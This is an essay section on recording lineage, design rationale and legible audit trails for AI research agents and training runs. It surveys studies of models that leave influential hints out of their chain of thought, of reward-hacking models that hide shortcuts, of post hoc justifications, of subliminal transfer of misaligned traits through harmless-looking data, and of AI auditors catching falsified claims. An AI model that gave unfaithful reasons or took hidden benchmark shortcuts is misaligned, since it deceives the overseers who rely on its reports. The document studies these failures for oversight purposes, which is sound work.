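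If an agent rewrites its own instructions, the format records the new version as a separate item, so that later readers can tell which version did what. If a company hides confidential content, it must keep the entry, because otherwise nobody could distinguish private evidence from missing evidence. The format is still a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest measuring whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with such records, and they accept that the format is useful only if it makes review easier. They consider the hardest open question to be granularity, or how small a thing deserves its own entry.

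### Measuring broken links

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It is designed to preserve the links from published evidence to an idea, from the idea to the code that ran, and from the experiment to the final claim. Before an experiment, the system records which comparison the experiment needs and which files it must produce. A separate checker then inspects the output before the work moves on.

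In one project, the system was supposed to add a correction to Graph WaveNet, an existing traffic-forecasting model. Its first attempt replaced the model instead and performed worse. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the added correction. If the description had stayed the same while the code changed, the score would have been attributed to a method that nobody had tested.

Wang and colleagues call an unresolved mismatch of this sort claim drift. Their audit sorts claims into supported, drifted (the records contradict the claim) and unverifiable (the records are insufficient to decide). The audit claim drift rate is then

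(drifted claims + unverifiable claims) ÷ all claims that need the link in question.

For example, 49 of XCIENTIST's claims in a project on memory for AI agents needed a link from idea to code. None had drifted and two were unverifiable, so the rate was 2/49, or 4.1 percent. Wang and colleagues applied the measure to XCIENTIST and three other research systems, EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and AI-Scientist-v2, on three projects. The table gives XCIENTIST's rate in percent, followed by the range for the other three.

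| Project | Evidence to idea | Idea to code | Experiment to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI agents | 11.6 (50.0–87.5) | 4.1 (41.7–100.0) | 5.8 (10.0–47.6) |
| Traffic forecasting | 16.7 (57.1–87.5) | 8.6 (81.3–100.0) | 3.6 (11.1–38.1) |
| Neural networks for heat equations | 8.3 (37.5–88.9) | 7.9 (37.5–77.3) | 7.5 (36.8–50.0) |

XCIENTIST did better in all nine comparisons, but a rate of 100 percent doesn't mean that every claim was false. Across the whole audit, the three other systems had 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 unverifiable cases out of 344, while XCIENTIST had 3 and 26 out of 362. EvoScientist had only one confirmed mismatch in 111 cases, about the same proportion as XCIENTIST. Most of the difference therefore came from missing records.

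Wang and colleagues had a stronger AI auditor with web access recheck all the unverifiable claims. Of the 172 from systems other than their own, 113 (about two thirds) turned out to be supported, 34 (a fifth) had drifted and 25 remained undecided. Nobody could have told the supported claims from the drifted ones using the original records alone. The new labels are uncertain, since people who reviewed 20 selected claims changed the labels of six, all to "supported". Wang and colleagues were also auditing their own system, which made about three times as many claims as each of the others, and some of its claims may have been easier to support.

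Even XCIENTIST's records did not always show what caused a success. Its final memory system answered questions better than the starting version while using 64 percent less text, but nobody had tested some of its components by removing them. Wang and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to the system as a whole. The researcher on Monday would likewise have to credit the agents' three changes as a group.

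Most research systems don't publish records this complete. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They conclude that tools for recording runs exist but that agents rarely complete the record on their own. Difficulty can't be the reason, because, as they note, the "Robot Scientist" projects in yeast genetics, which began two decades ago, already logged their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form. The survey covers published systems, and AI companies may keep better records internally. Still, a company whose infrastructure saves seeds and traces automatically doesn't have to rely on a person or an agent to remember.

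### Why runs are hard to repeat

Rerunning an experiment is much easier than rerunning the agent that designed it. Fujimura's reviewer could reproduce every number because the code already existed and ran without an AI model. The same agent, given the same instructions again, might write different code because language models usually generate each word partly at random. Rasheed and colleagues note that ordinary logs don't record the choices a model makes along the way.

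Barnes lists what a project would have to publish before others could replay an agent's work. The list includes the agent's instruction files, the full conversation, the model behind each prompt, and a log of every change to a file, whoever or whatever made it. The log is needed because the conversation transcript would miss edits that people make by hand.

A complete record doesn't help if the model has since disappeared. Many agents use a model over the internet, and the provider can change it without changing its name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* therefore has TRACE save both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. This exposes a substitution only if the provider reports it. Barnes prefers models with public weights, which anyone can keep. A company whose agents run on its own models has the same advantage if it stores the old versions. Outside data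 changes too. Fujimura's published records contain instructions for downloading the data and checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents. A later reader can use a checksum to detect that a file has changed, but not to recover the original.

Hardware also adds small differences. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When thousands of chips add up their contributions in whatever order they finish, two runs of identical code can produce slightly different weights, and further training can magnify the difference.

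However, an investigator often doesn't need an exact copy. In the weekend example, repeated runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Two runs will often differ by a full point, so a single disappointing rerun would prove little. The average of four reruns has a standard error of 0.35 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a real two-point gain from one that was due to chance.

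### What lineage adds when nobody can read the weights

This effort would be misplaced if facts about training were a poor guide to how a model behaves, as critics of the first premise suspect. Research on subliminal learning tests this view unusually directly because it studies harmful data that looks harmless.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) started with a "teacher" model that had some trait, such as a fondness for owls. They trained a "student" model on sequences of numbers written by the teacher, and the student came to prefer owls too, even though the data contained only numbers. The experiment also worked with a misaligned teacher, meaning one with broadly harmful tendencies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes two safeguards in the design. The researchers filtered out explicit and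 subtle references to the trait, and they trained a second student on data from a model without the trait, for comparison.

A person could read every number in such a dataset and find nothing wrong, nor any sign of which model wrote it. A lineage record would identify that model, so someone could examine it for unwanted traits. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model, so the ancestry of both models matters too, and the text doesn't reveal that either.

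Later work has extended the finding to data closer to what research agents produce. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with code instead of numbers, after removing samples that mentioned the trait and using another AI model to look for subtle hints. It also traced the effect to a single steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal values that pushes its behaviour in one direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that a skill can also be passed on this way. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at counting letters, a task on which the teacher scored 95.2 percent.

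*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), from the University of Chicago, seriously challenges these findings. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. In its experiments, the effect strengthened and then weakened as the size of the addition grew, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on details such as whether training and testing used the same opening instruction. If this holds generally, a company that fine-tunes all of a model's weights faces much less risk from innocent-looking data. According to Nature Asia, the original researchers also acknowledge that the traits they tested were simple.

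*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. An investigator therefore can't clear a batch of data just because the model that generated it and the student have different base models.

I think a modest form of the first premise holds. Developers can use lineage to work out which model to suspect and which traits to test for, which is valuable because nobody can test a finished model for every possible trait. To learn whether a trait passed to the student, and how strongly, they still have to test the student or retrain it without the suspect data.

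In the experiments, researchers can give a teacher model its trait either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a one-line instruction to love cats. In the second case, the model's name and version would be the same as those of a teacher without the trait. A record of synthetic data should therefore include both the generating model's identity and the instructions it received.

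## Design rationale: recording why a choice was made

A provenance record can trace a batch of training text to the model that wrote it, but the reason an agent chose that text belongs in the design rationale. Infrastructure can capture a file change because the change exists whether or not anyone describes it. A reason has to come from whoever made the choice, so even if nobody has tampered with the record, readers still have to judge whether the stated reason is accurate.

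Saving an agent's chain of thought doesn't solve this, because even a complete record is still the model's own account of what it was doing.

*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a run can fail at many different points, so the final result doesn't show which choices were appropriate. Reviewers therefore want the reasons for each choice. To judge it, they need to know the context in which the agent made it and what the agent was trying to achieve.

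### Earlier attempts to record reasons

Engineers have tried to record the reasons for their choices since about 1970, when Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems. A group using one writes down each issue as a question, along with the positions people take on it and the arguments for and against each position. An argument can lead to a new issue, so the record grows into a network.

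Around 1990, Allan MacLean and colleagues at a Xerox laboratory developed a notation called questions, options and criteria. For the weekend's data mixture, the question might be where to get more worked solutions to mathematics problems. The options might be to pay people to write them, repeat the existing ones, or generate them with a model. The criteria might include cost and the risk of passing on unwanted traits. Generation does well on cost and badly on risk, so a reader who later worries more about the risk can see which decision to reopen. But designers can draw up the chart after they have decided, and it may not follow the order of their thinking.

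Software teams increasingly use architecture decision records, which are short text files kept beside the code. The *Decision log* of Drupal, an open-source web software project, follows a typical template with sections for status, context, decision and consequences. One entry records the decision to let a link point to an item's original source instead of the site's own copy. Anyone who makes a new architectural choice must add a record in the same commit as the code change, so that the reasons are written down before people forget them.

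Most attempts to capture reasons more fully have not been widely adopted. *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs* (2024) notes that researchers have built several systems for this purpose but practising developers don't use them. Kato and Hori (*Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*) name high cost, unseen benefits and difficulty of use as barriers. According to *Changing our view on design evaluation meetings methodology*, Buckingham Shum and Hammond's 1990s review of argument notations found evidence that a notation can improve its users' reasoning but can also get in the way, and that fitting knowledge into a semi-formal scheme takes extra work.

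Teams usually record their decisions but not the reasons for them. A practitioner quoted in *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019) says "we don't really document the why, we document the what." The reasons come up in corridors and meetings, and people who weren't there usually can't find them later. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) searched the documents surrounding 63 code changes for nine components of a rationale. It found at least one component for 62 of the changes, but goals and needs appeared much more often than the rest, and no document mentioned constraints or dependencies. In an earlier study that the paper cites, developers ranked "alternatives" as one of the components that are hardest to find and that teams record least often.

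There is also little evidence about how much a fuller record would help. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) found few studies of whether documented rationale is useful, and only one that measured performance in a controlled setting. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) cites two controlled experiments in which the value of a piece of rationale depended on its category and the reader's task. For example, a list of assumptions might help someone adapt a design but be useless to someone fixing a bug. This favours a short record written for a known purpose over a form that tries to cover everything.

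### Current decision records

An AI agent can write a page of reasons in seconds, so recent proposals focus more on who made each choice and on the failures that people tend to leave out.

Trattner observed in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, December 2026) that journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. *Disclosure is not documentation* also calls for a structured record of the task, the tool, the prompts and how people verified the output. A team could fill in all of these fields for the weekend run without explaining why batch 17 went into the mixture.

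A decision log described in the UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* records whether a person or an AI proposed an approach, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the team accepted, revised or rejected it. In five projects at the University of California, Berkeley, AI carried out 74 percent of contributions under human direction, and people corrected or overrode AI work more than 12 percent of the time.

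Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, add a separate step for acceptance. Their software, TRACE-OS, links each instruction to what the agent chose, what checks were run and who accepted the result. It shows when nobody has accepted a result, so on Monday morning the researcher would see that the new mixture still needed a decision. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite acknowledge that the software doesn't guarantee better research, and have not yet run their planned comparison of teams with and without it.

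*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) proposes the most detailed format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), as a replacement for the scientific paper. An ARA is a folder of linked files that hold the scientific reasoning, the code, the raw results and an exploration graph. The graph has entries for questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. A decision entry gives the choice, the alternatives and the evidence, much as Rittel's scheme did. A dead-end entry gives the hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned.

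Each event is also labeled as the researcher's own, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the researcher. An AI suggestion keeps its label until the researcher explicitly confirms it. Nobody was present during the weekend run, so nearly every event would have an AI label and none would have human confirmation.

When a session ends, an AI agent fills in these entries automatically. It follows a set of instructions called the Live Research Manager to review the conversation, code changes and results, and sort the important events into the graph. The transcript gives it good evidence of who first proposed a mixture. Its only evidence of the reason is the explanation written by the research agent, also an AI, which it summarizes in the entry.

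Liu and colleagues tested how well AI agents could answer questions from an ARA compared with a conventional write-up and its code. On 35 questions about dead ends, rejected alternatives and lessons, accuracy was 81.4 percent with the ARA and 15.7 percent with the write-up and code. The write-ups contained almost nothing about failures, so the gap mostly reflects how much they leave out. The test also used ARAs compiled afterwards from existing files and transcripts, so it didn't measure how well the Live Research Manager captures decisions as they happen.

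Records of failure can also narrow a reader's search. On each of five open-ended research tasks, agents with an ARA made useful progress sooner, but agents without one finished ahead on two. In one of those two cases, the agent without the record invented a way to compress its input, while the other stuck to a design recommended in the record.

### Two records of the same data mixture

A poor decision record for the weekend's mixture might read:

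> We added high-quality synthetic data to the mixture to improve diversity and strengthen reasoning. The benchmark score rose by two points.

Both sentences may be true, but they would fit almost any mixture. They include no alternative, and no later finding could show that the stated reason was wrong. They may also lead readers to credit the mixture with the gain, although the agents also changed the reward model and the code.

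A good record could still be short. In the invented example below, an agent wrote the first four entries at 1:50 on Sunday morning, before generating any text, and added the rest that evening.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the mixture include worked solutions from another model, and in what proportion? |
| Fault | On 200 test problems, the old model skipped a step in 71 answers. |
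| Options | Keep the old mixture; repeat the 900 human-written solutions more often; make generated solutions 10 or 20 percent of the mixture. |
| Prediction | The new model will skip fewer steps. Answers that need no calculation will not change. |
| Choice | 20 percent. An agent proposed this, and no person has confirmed it. |
| Case against the others | The old mixture leaves the fault in place. Repetition would show the model each human solution about 30 times. The 10 percent version scored 0.3 points lower in one run, which could be chance. |
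| Result | The new model skipped a step in 44 answers. Nobody has tested the answers that need no calculation. |
| Still unknown | Whether the mixture or the adjusted reward model reduced the skipped steps. |

The researcher can check nearly everything in this table against captured records. The time of the prediction matters because it shows that the agent made the prediction before it knew the result. The record also shows that the agents had no good reason to prefer 20 percent to 10. A template that required a reason for every number would have encouraged them to make one up.

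### Cause, reason and justification

Even the good record doesn't show whether the skipped steps led the agent to choose that mixture. Three things are easy to confuse here: the *cause*, which is whatever produced the choice; the *stated reason*, which is the agent's explanation; and a *justification*, which is evidence or argument that would support the choice, whatever led to it.

Suppose the agent picked the generated solutions because they resembled the benchmark's questions, but gave as its reason that they would fix skipped steps. That account would be unfaithful. If repeated runs later confirmed that the solutions did fix skipped steps, the company would still have some justification for keeping the mixture. An agent could also faithfully report that it had picked text because it looked like the test, and nobody should accept that as a justification.

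Whether a reader needs the justification for a choice or its cause depends on what they want to do. A researcher who is deciding whether to keep the data mixture mainly needs a justification, which can be tested without knowing the agent's motives. Someone who wants to know whether agents are tailoring the training data to the benchmark needs the cause, because it helps predict what the agents will do next time.

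The evidence an agent collects may have little to do with its choice. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a molecule. The agent retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. A file-access log would show the list among the inputs to the answer. Another agent noticed that its proposed molecule conflicted with a measurement and submitted it anyway.

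Software can write justifications after the fact as part of its normal operation. In the simulation described in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a model wrote a reason for an action, but the program then drew the action at random from a set of probabilities. Among 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose reasons other agents could see, the action contradicted the written reason in 27.2 percent. The program discarded those reasons. It had the model write a new one to fit the action in 11.0 percent of all the decisions and left the space blank in the other 16.2 percent. The paper calls the new reasons post hoc justifications. A record should therefore say when each reason was written, although the mismatch came from the simulation's design and the numbers don't measure how often ordinary agents do this.

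### Whether models' stated reasons reflect what drove them

Researchers can test faithfulness when they control the cause of a model's answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint very probably caused the switch. They then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

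Anthropic ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate in the same study at under 20 percent. The exact figure depends on how the results are summarized, but it is well below half in every version.

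Anthropic also found that when models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. This result is more worrying for research agents, because an agent that has learned to raise a benchmark score by a shortcut might likewise give a respectable reason for its data mixture and leave out the shortcut.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, the same six types of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by type of hint, and the rate for hints that appealed to consistency was only 35.5 percent. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to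 12.9 percentage points.

These results suggest that a company can't infer from tests on another model whether its own agents are faithful. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. A good result for one kind of influence may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Which text a company keeps may matter as much as which model it uses. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' answers with the thinking text the models wrote first, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

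| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in the first study, mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 92.5 percent of cases. A company that kept only such a model's final summaries would lose most of the evidence of what had influenced the model. However, the study used a crude search for words such as "professor" or "pattern", which could miss paraphrases and count words that had nothing to do with the model's reason.

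Choosing a data mixture also differs from answering a multiple-choice question because an agent may have to write out its comparison of several mixtures to make the choice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. But it also cites evidence that models can settle on an answer early and keep writing long afterwards, so a careful-looking comparison could still have had no effect on the choice.

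Other tests alter or remove the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, including asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting a mistake, and replacing the reasoning with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the original reasoning. These tests show whether the reasoning mattered, but they don't necessarily identify the real cause of the answer.

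The most useful test for a decision record may be the one in *Position* (2026), which changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes too. In the weekend example, engineers could give copies of the agent the same files, except that the error report would show no skipped steps. Because agents behave partly at random, the engineers might run 20 copies with the original report and 20 with the altered one. If 18 of the first group and 17 of the second asked for generated solutions, the skipped steps were probably not decisive. The company can run this test only if it has saved the agent's full context and the right version of its model.

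An agent's reasons can be useful even when they are incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can remain highly informative for monitoring despite being unfaithful. An investigator has a valuable lead if an agent writes that it chose some data because the data resembled the test, but learns much less if the agent writes nothing of the kind. This applies even to agents that don't intend to mislead anyone.

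### When the only reason is the score

Now suppose no agent had a reason for choosing the mixture. Over the weekend, a program varied the proportions of the 60 batches at random 400 times, trained a model on each version and kept the one that scored best. If the researcher asks why batch 17 makes up 3.1 percent of the mixture, the only faithful answer is that the best-scoring version happened to contain that much of it.

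Real systems come close to this. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which an agent proposes a code change, trains a model briefly and keeps the change only if the score improves. The agent may have had a reason to try each change, but the score alone determines which changes are kept. *TRIZ^a* (2026) presents a system that records both the reason for each change and the result. It saves the problem the agent diagnosed and the principle it used, drawn from a Soviet theory of invention called TRIZ, along with the tests and the final decision. The agent's reason for trying a change may still not explain why the change worked.

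A record requirement could accept "it scored best" as a true reason for the final choice, but the search also involved choices with reasons of their own, such as which benchmark to use, how many versions to try and when to stop. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists ways researchers can change such choices after seeing results, for example by redefining the outcome or excluding inconvenient runs. The record should therefore contain the selection rule as it stood before the search, and all 400 scores.

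Even then, the winning score exaggerates the winner's quality. Suppose the true quality of the 400 mixtures follows a bell curve around the old recipe's score, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.7. The expected share of an observed gain that is real is then

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.16.

On these assumptions, a two-point gain corresponds to a real improvement of about 0.3 points.

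Alternatively, an agent could be required to explain a choice afterwards. It will almost certainly produce something plausible, and a reader may not be able to tell whether it is right. Ding and colleagues cite research in which judges who read the log of a finished run did little better than chance at finding the step responsible for the outcome. Rerunning the task with one step changed worked far better. A later explanation is therefore worth having if somebody tests a prediction based on it and it is labeled in the record as a later explanation.

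Such tests can be practical. The weekend's three changes (to the mixture, the reward model and the code) can be on or off in eight combinations. Four runs of each would take 32 runs, or 8 percent of the weekend's 400. Testing the 60 batches is harder, because they allow more than a billion billion combinations, but engineers could remove all the generated text at once, or one group of batches at a time. They would learn which parts of the mixture help, but they might not learn why.

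The strictest option is to forbid any change that nobody can explain. This would rule out many useful improvements, which would hurt the company. It would also lead agents and people to invent reasons so that their changes could go ahead, and the honest answer "we tried 400 and kept the best" would disappear from the records.

The requirement should depend on what the change could damage. For an ordinary setting, such as the length of a training stage, it should be enough to record the selection rule, all the scores and a few successful reruns. That shouldn't be enough for a change to the reward model, the monitoring of agents or a safety test, because a benchmark score doesn't measure what else the change altered. The company should adopt such a change only after somebody has proposed and tested an explanation of why it works. The random mixture falls in between. Nobody needs to explain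 why batch 17 makes up 3.1 percent of it, but the company should test the new model for the unwanted traits of the model that wrote the text before keeping it.

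## Legibility: whether anyone can read the record

A researcher could read the half-page decision record for the weekend's data mixture in a couple of minutes. But the agents made hundreds of other choices that weekend, and a large AI company has thousands of agents. Even if every entry were accurate and well written, someone or something would still have to read them all.

### A record, a reader, a question and a time limit

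Legibility, as defined earlier, depends on the reader, the question and the time available. The same files can be useful for one question and useless for another.

In a few minutes, an engineer with the full record of the weekend run can find out which model wrote batch 17 by following five links from the new model back to the generation job. But even an hour is far too little time to find out whether the agents did anything that should stop the company from using the new model. Yin and colleagues described a single automated run that logged more than 800 events. If each of the 400 experiments logged that many, the record would contain 320,000 events. Reading them at five seconds each would take 444 hours, or about 11 working weeks.

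A record ten times as large would barely slow the search for batch 17, because the engineer would still follow five links. The open-ended search would take ten times as long, because the fault could be anywhere in the record. Links and indexes therefore help an investigator who knows what to look for much more than they help a researcher who has to decide on Monday whether anything is wrong.

The agents' one-page summary has the opposite problem: it is quick to read, but it leaves out the 399 losing experiments.

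Legibility is easy to confuse with transparency, reproducibility and interpretability. If the company gives a regulator a copy of every file from the weekend, the run is *transparent* to the regulator, even if nobody there can find anything in the files. If engineers can repeat the winning experiment and get a similar score, the run is *reproducible*, even if they don't know why anyone chose that recipe. If researchers could explain from the weights why the new model skips fewer steps, the model would be *interpretable*, even if the company had lost every file about how it was made. *DiscoveryAgent* also separates transparency, meaning that the record is available, from auditability, meaning that someone can question it and trace its claims.

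A law that required only "legible records" would be nearly impossible to break, because a company could always claim that a patient enough reader would understand them. The American bank guidance set a more specific standard by naming a reader. A company could go further and measure legibility directly. It could give the files and ten questions to an engineer who took no part in the weekend run, allow half an hour, and count the correct answers.

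### How much there is to read

Anthropic has had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Suppose each agent leaves one entry a day and each entry takes two minutes to read. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 125 people working eight hours each.

Both the entry rate and the reading time are assumptions. One entry a day is probably low for agents that can run hundreds of experiments in a weekend, and at ten entries a day the company would need 1,250 readers. Two minutes is enough to read a table like the one for the data mixture, but not to check its numbers against the runs. But most entries would be trivial. If the company could safely discard 95 percent of them, six or seven people could read the rest at one entry a day, though the company would need a reliable way to tell which 5 percent to keep.

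Reading a random sample would help find common faults. If 1 entry in 100 contained a serious fault, a person who read 299 random entries, which would take about ten hours, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if only one of the 30,000 entries concerned a sabotaged experiment, a sample of that size would have a 1 percent chance of including it, and the reader might not recognize the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues do similar arithmetic to decide how many comprehension audits a company needs, and conclude that when failures are uncommon, auditors need other clues about where to look.

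AI companies seem to be moving towards a system in which people read only what software brings to their attention. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described AI adoption as a series of steps, and he places Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues, people on step 3 manage only by exception, and the process doesn't require documentation that a person could understand. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. This description fits the weekly figures reported earlier, in which about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts reach a person. If the software misses a problem, people are unlikely to find it by reading.

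### What reviewers read

Code review offers the best evidence about how people cope with more material. A developer proposes a change (a pull request), and a colleague is supposed to read it and comment before anyone merges it into the codebase. Like readers of provenance records, code reviewers have limited time to find out what someone else did and whether it is acceptable. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release.

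Bodkin and colleagues studied the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 through June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. High-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, and the "ordinary" rows below cover all other accounts.

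| Who submitted the change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still review most changes from ordinary accounts. Weighting projects by their number of contributors eliminates the lower review rate for changes with detected AI use, so that difference may reflect which projects use AI rather than how reviewers treat AI's code. Among the 332 projects that were active throughout, the review rate for high-volume accounts fell only to about 40 percent, but these accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7 to 15.2 percent. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone,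 so some may not use AI.

Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, mostly because changes got larger. Based on the study's totals, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments.

Comments are a poor measure of attention. A reviewer may read every line and write nothing because nothing is wrong, or may comment on a variable name and skip the rest. AI reviewers may already have caught the small mistakes that people used to point out. The line counts include software-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. The study also misses AI use that leaves no trace, so the rows without detected AI use contain some AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason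 to investigate rather than proof that people understand less. They also acknowledge that open-source projects differ from the internal work of AI companies.

Scrutiny can be much lighter elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Ideally the reverse would be true, since core members know the code best.

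*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

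Code quality apparently didn't suffer. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. This is evidence that a company can do with less human reading, at least for ordinary software. But developers can only undo or fix a fault that somebody has noticed. Customers complain when a feature stops working, but nobody complains when a batch of training text gives a model an unwanted trait, so a training pipeline could have the same flat figures and a serious problem. He and colleagues also point out that the company's target, the number of merged changes, measured the increase in speed but not the drop in human reading.

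Reviewers may also be reading for different things. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 71 percent agreed that their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. If AI catches the typing errors and people concentrate on whether a change solves the right problem, fewer comments per line could be an improvement. However, more developers agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less beforehand. Reviewers then have to work out the intent from the change itself, which is harder without a good design rationale.

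Developers who used AI for reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This doesn't show that the tools fail, because developers with more to review may be more likely to use them, and only 9 percent of the people Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable answers. But it is a reason not to assume that AI review solves the problem by itself. The developers found it more helpful when their organizations gave review more support and when authors checked more of their own work before asking for a review. For the weekend run, that could mean requiring the agents, before they ask for the researcher's time, to rerun the winner, link each claim to its evidence and list what they haven't tested.

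### Letting AI read the record

People may not need to read the record if AI can do it for them. DiscoveryAgent's developers tested this in the comparison mentioned earlier. They used audit agents, which are AI agents that search a project's files and report what they find, to check 50 claims from each of three research systems. All three systems had done the same astronomy task, classifying stars whose brightness varies.

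The developers first falsified 25 of each system's 50 claims, for example by inflating numbers, deleting caveats or describing checks that had never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditors ran on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

*DiscoveryAgent* reports the results as F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged) with precision (the share of flagged claims that really were false):

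F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67 because half the claims were false. The scores in the table are for Sol.

| System | How it organized its record | F1 with the record | F1 with the report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | A saved checkpoint for each step, grouped by round, with a version history and a running summary | 0.965 | 0.268 |
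| Kosmos | 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files | Lower | 0.135 |
| General coding agent | One growing folder of logs, code, data and results | Lower | 0.315 |

Without the records, the auditors missed most of the false claims. With DiscoveryAgent's record, Terra and Luna scored close to Sol, but with the other two records they fell further behind Sol. Good organization seems to matter most when the reader is less capable, which is a reason to expect it to help people too.

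The auditors' mistakes show how a record can contain the evidence and still be illegible. The falsified Kosmos report put data coverage at 58.7 percent, when the true value was 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary file just pointed to another file that contained the number. The developers had removed a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors of that report missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

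DiscoveryAgent still led after the developers adjusted for differences in how hard the falsified claims were to spot. But the test covered only one task, and the developers falsified the reports but not the records. The test therefore shows how well an auditor can catch a report that contradicts an accurate record, but provides little evidence about how well an auditor can catch errors in the record itself.

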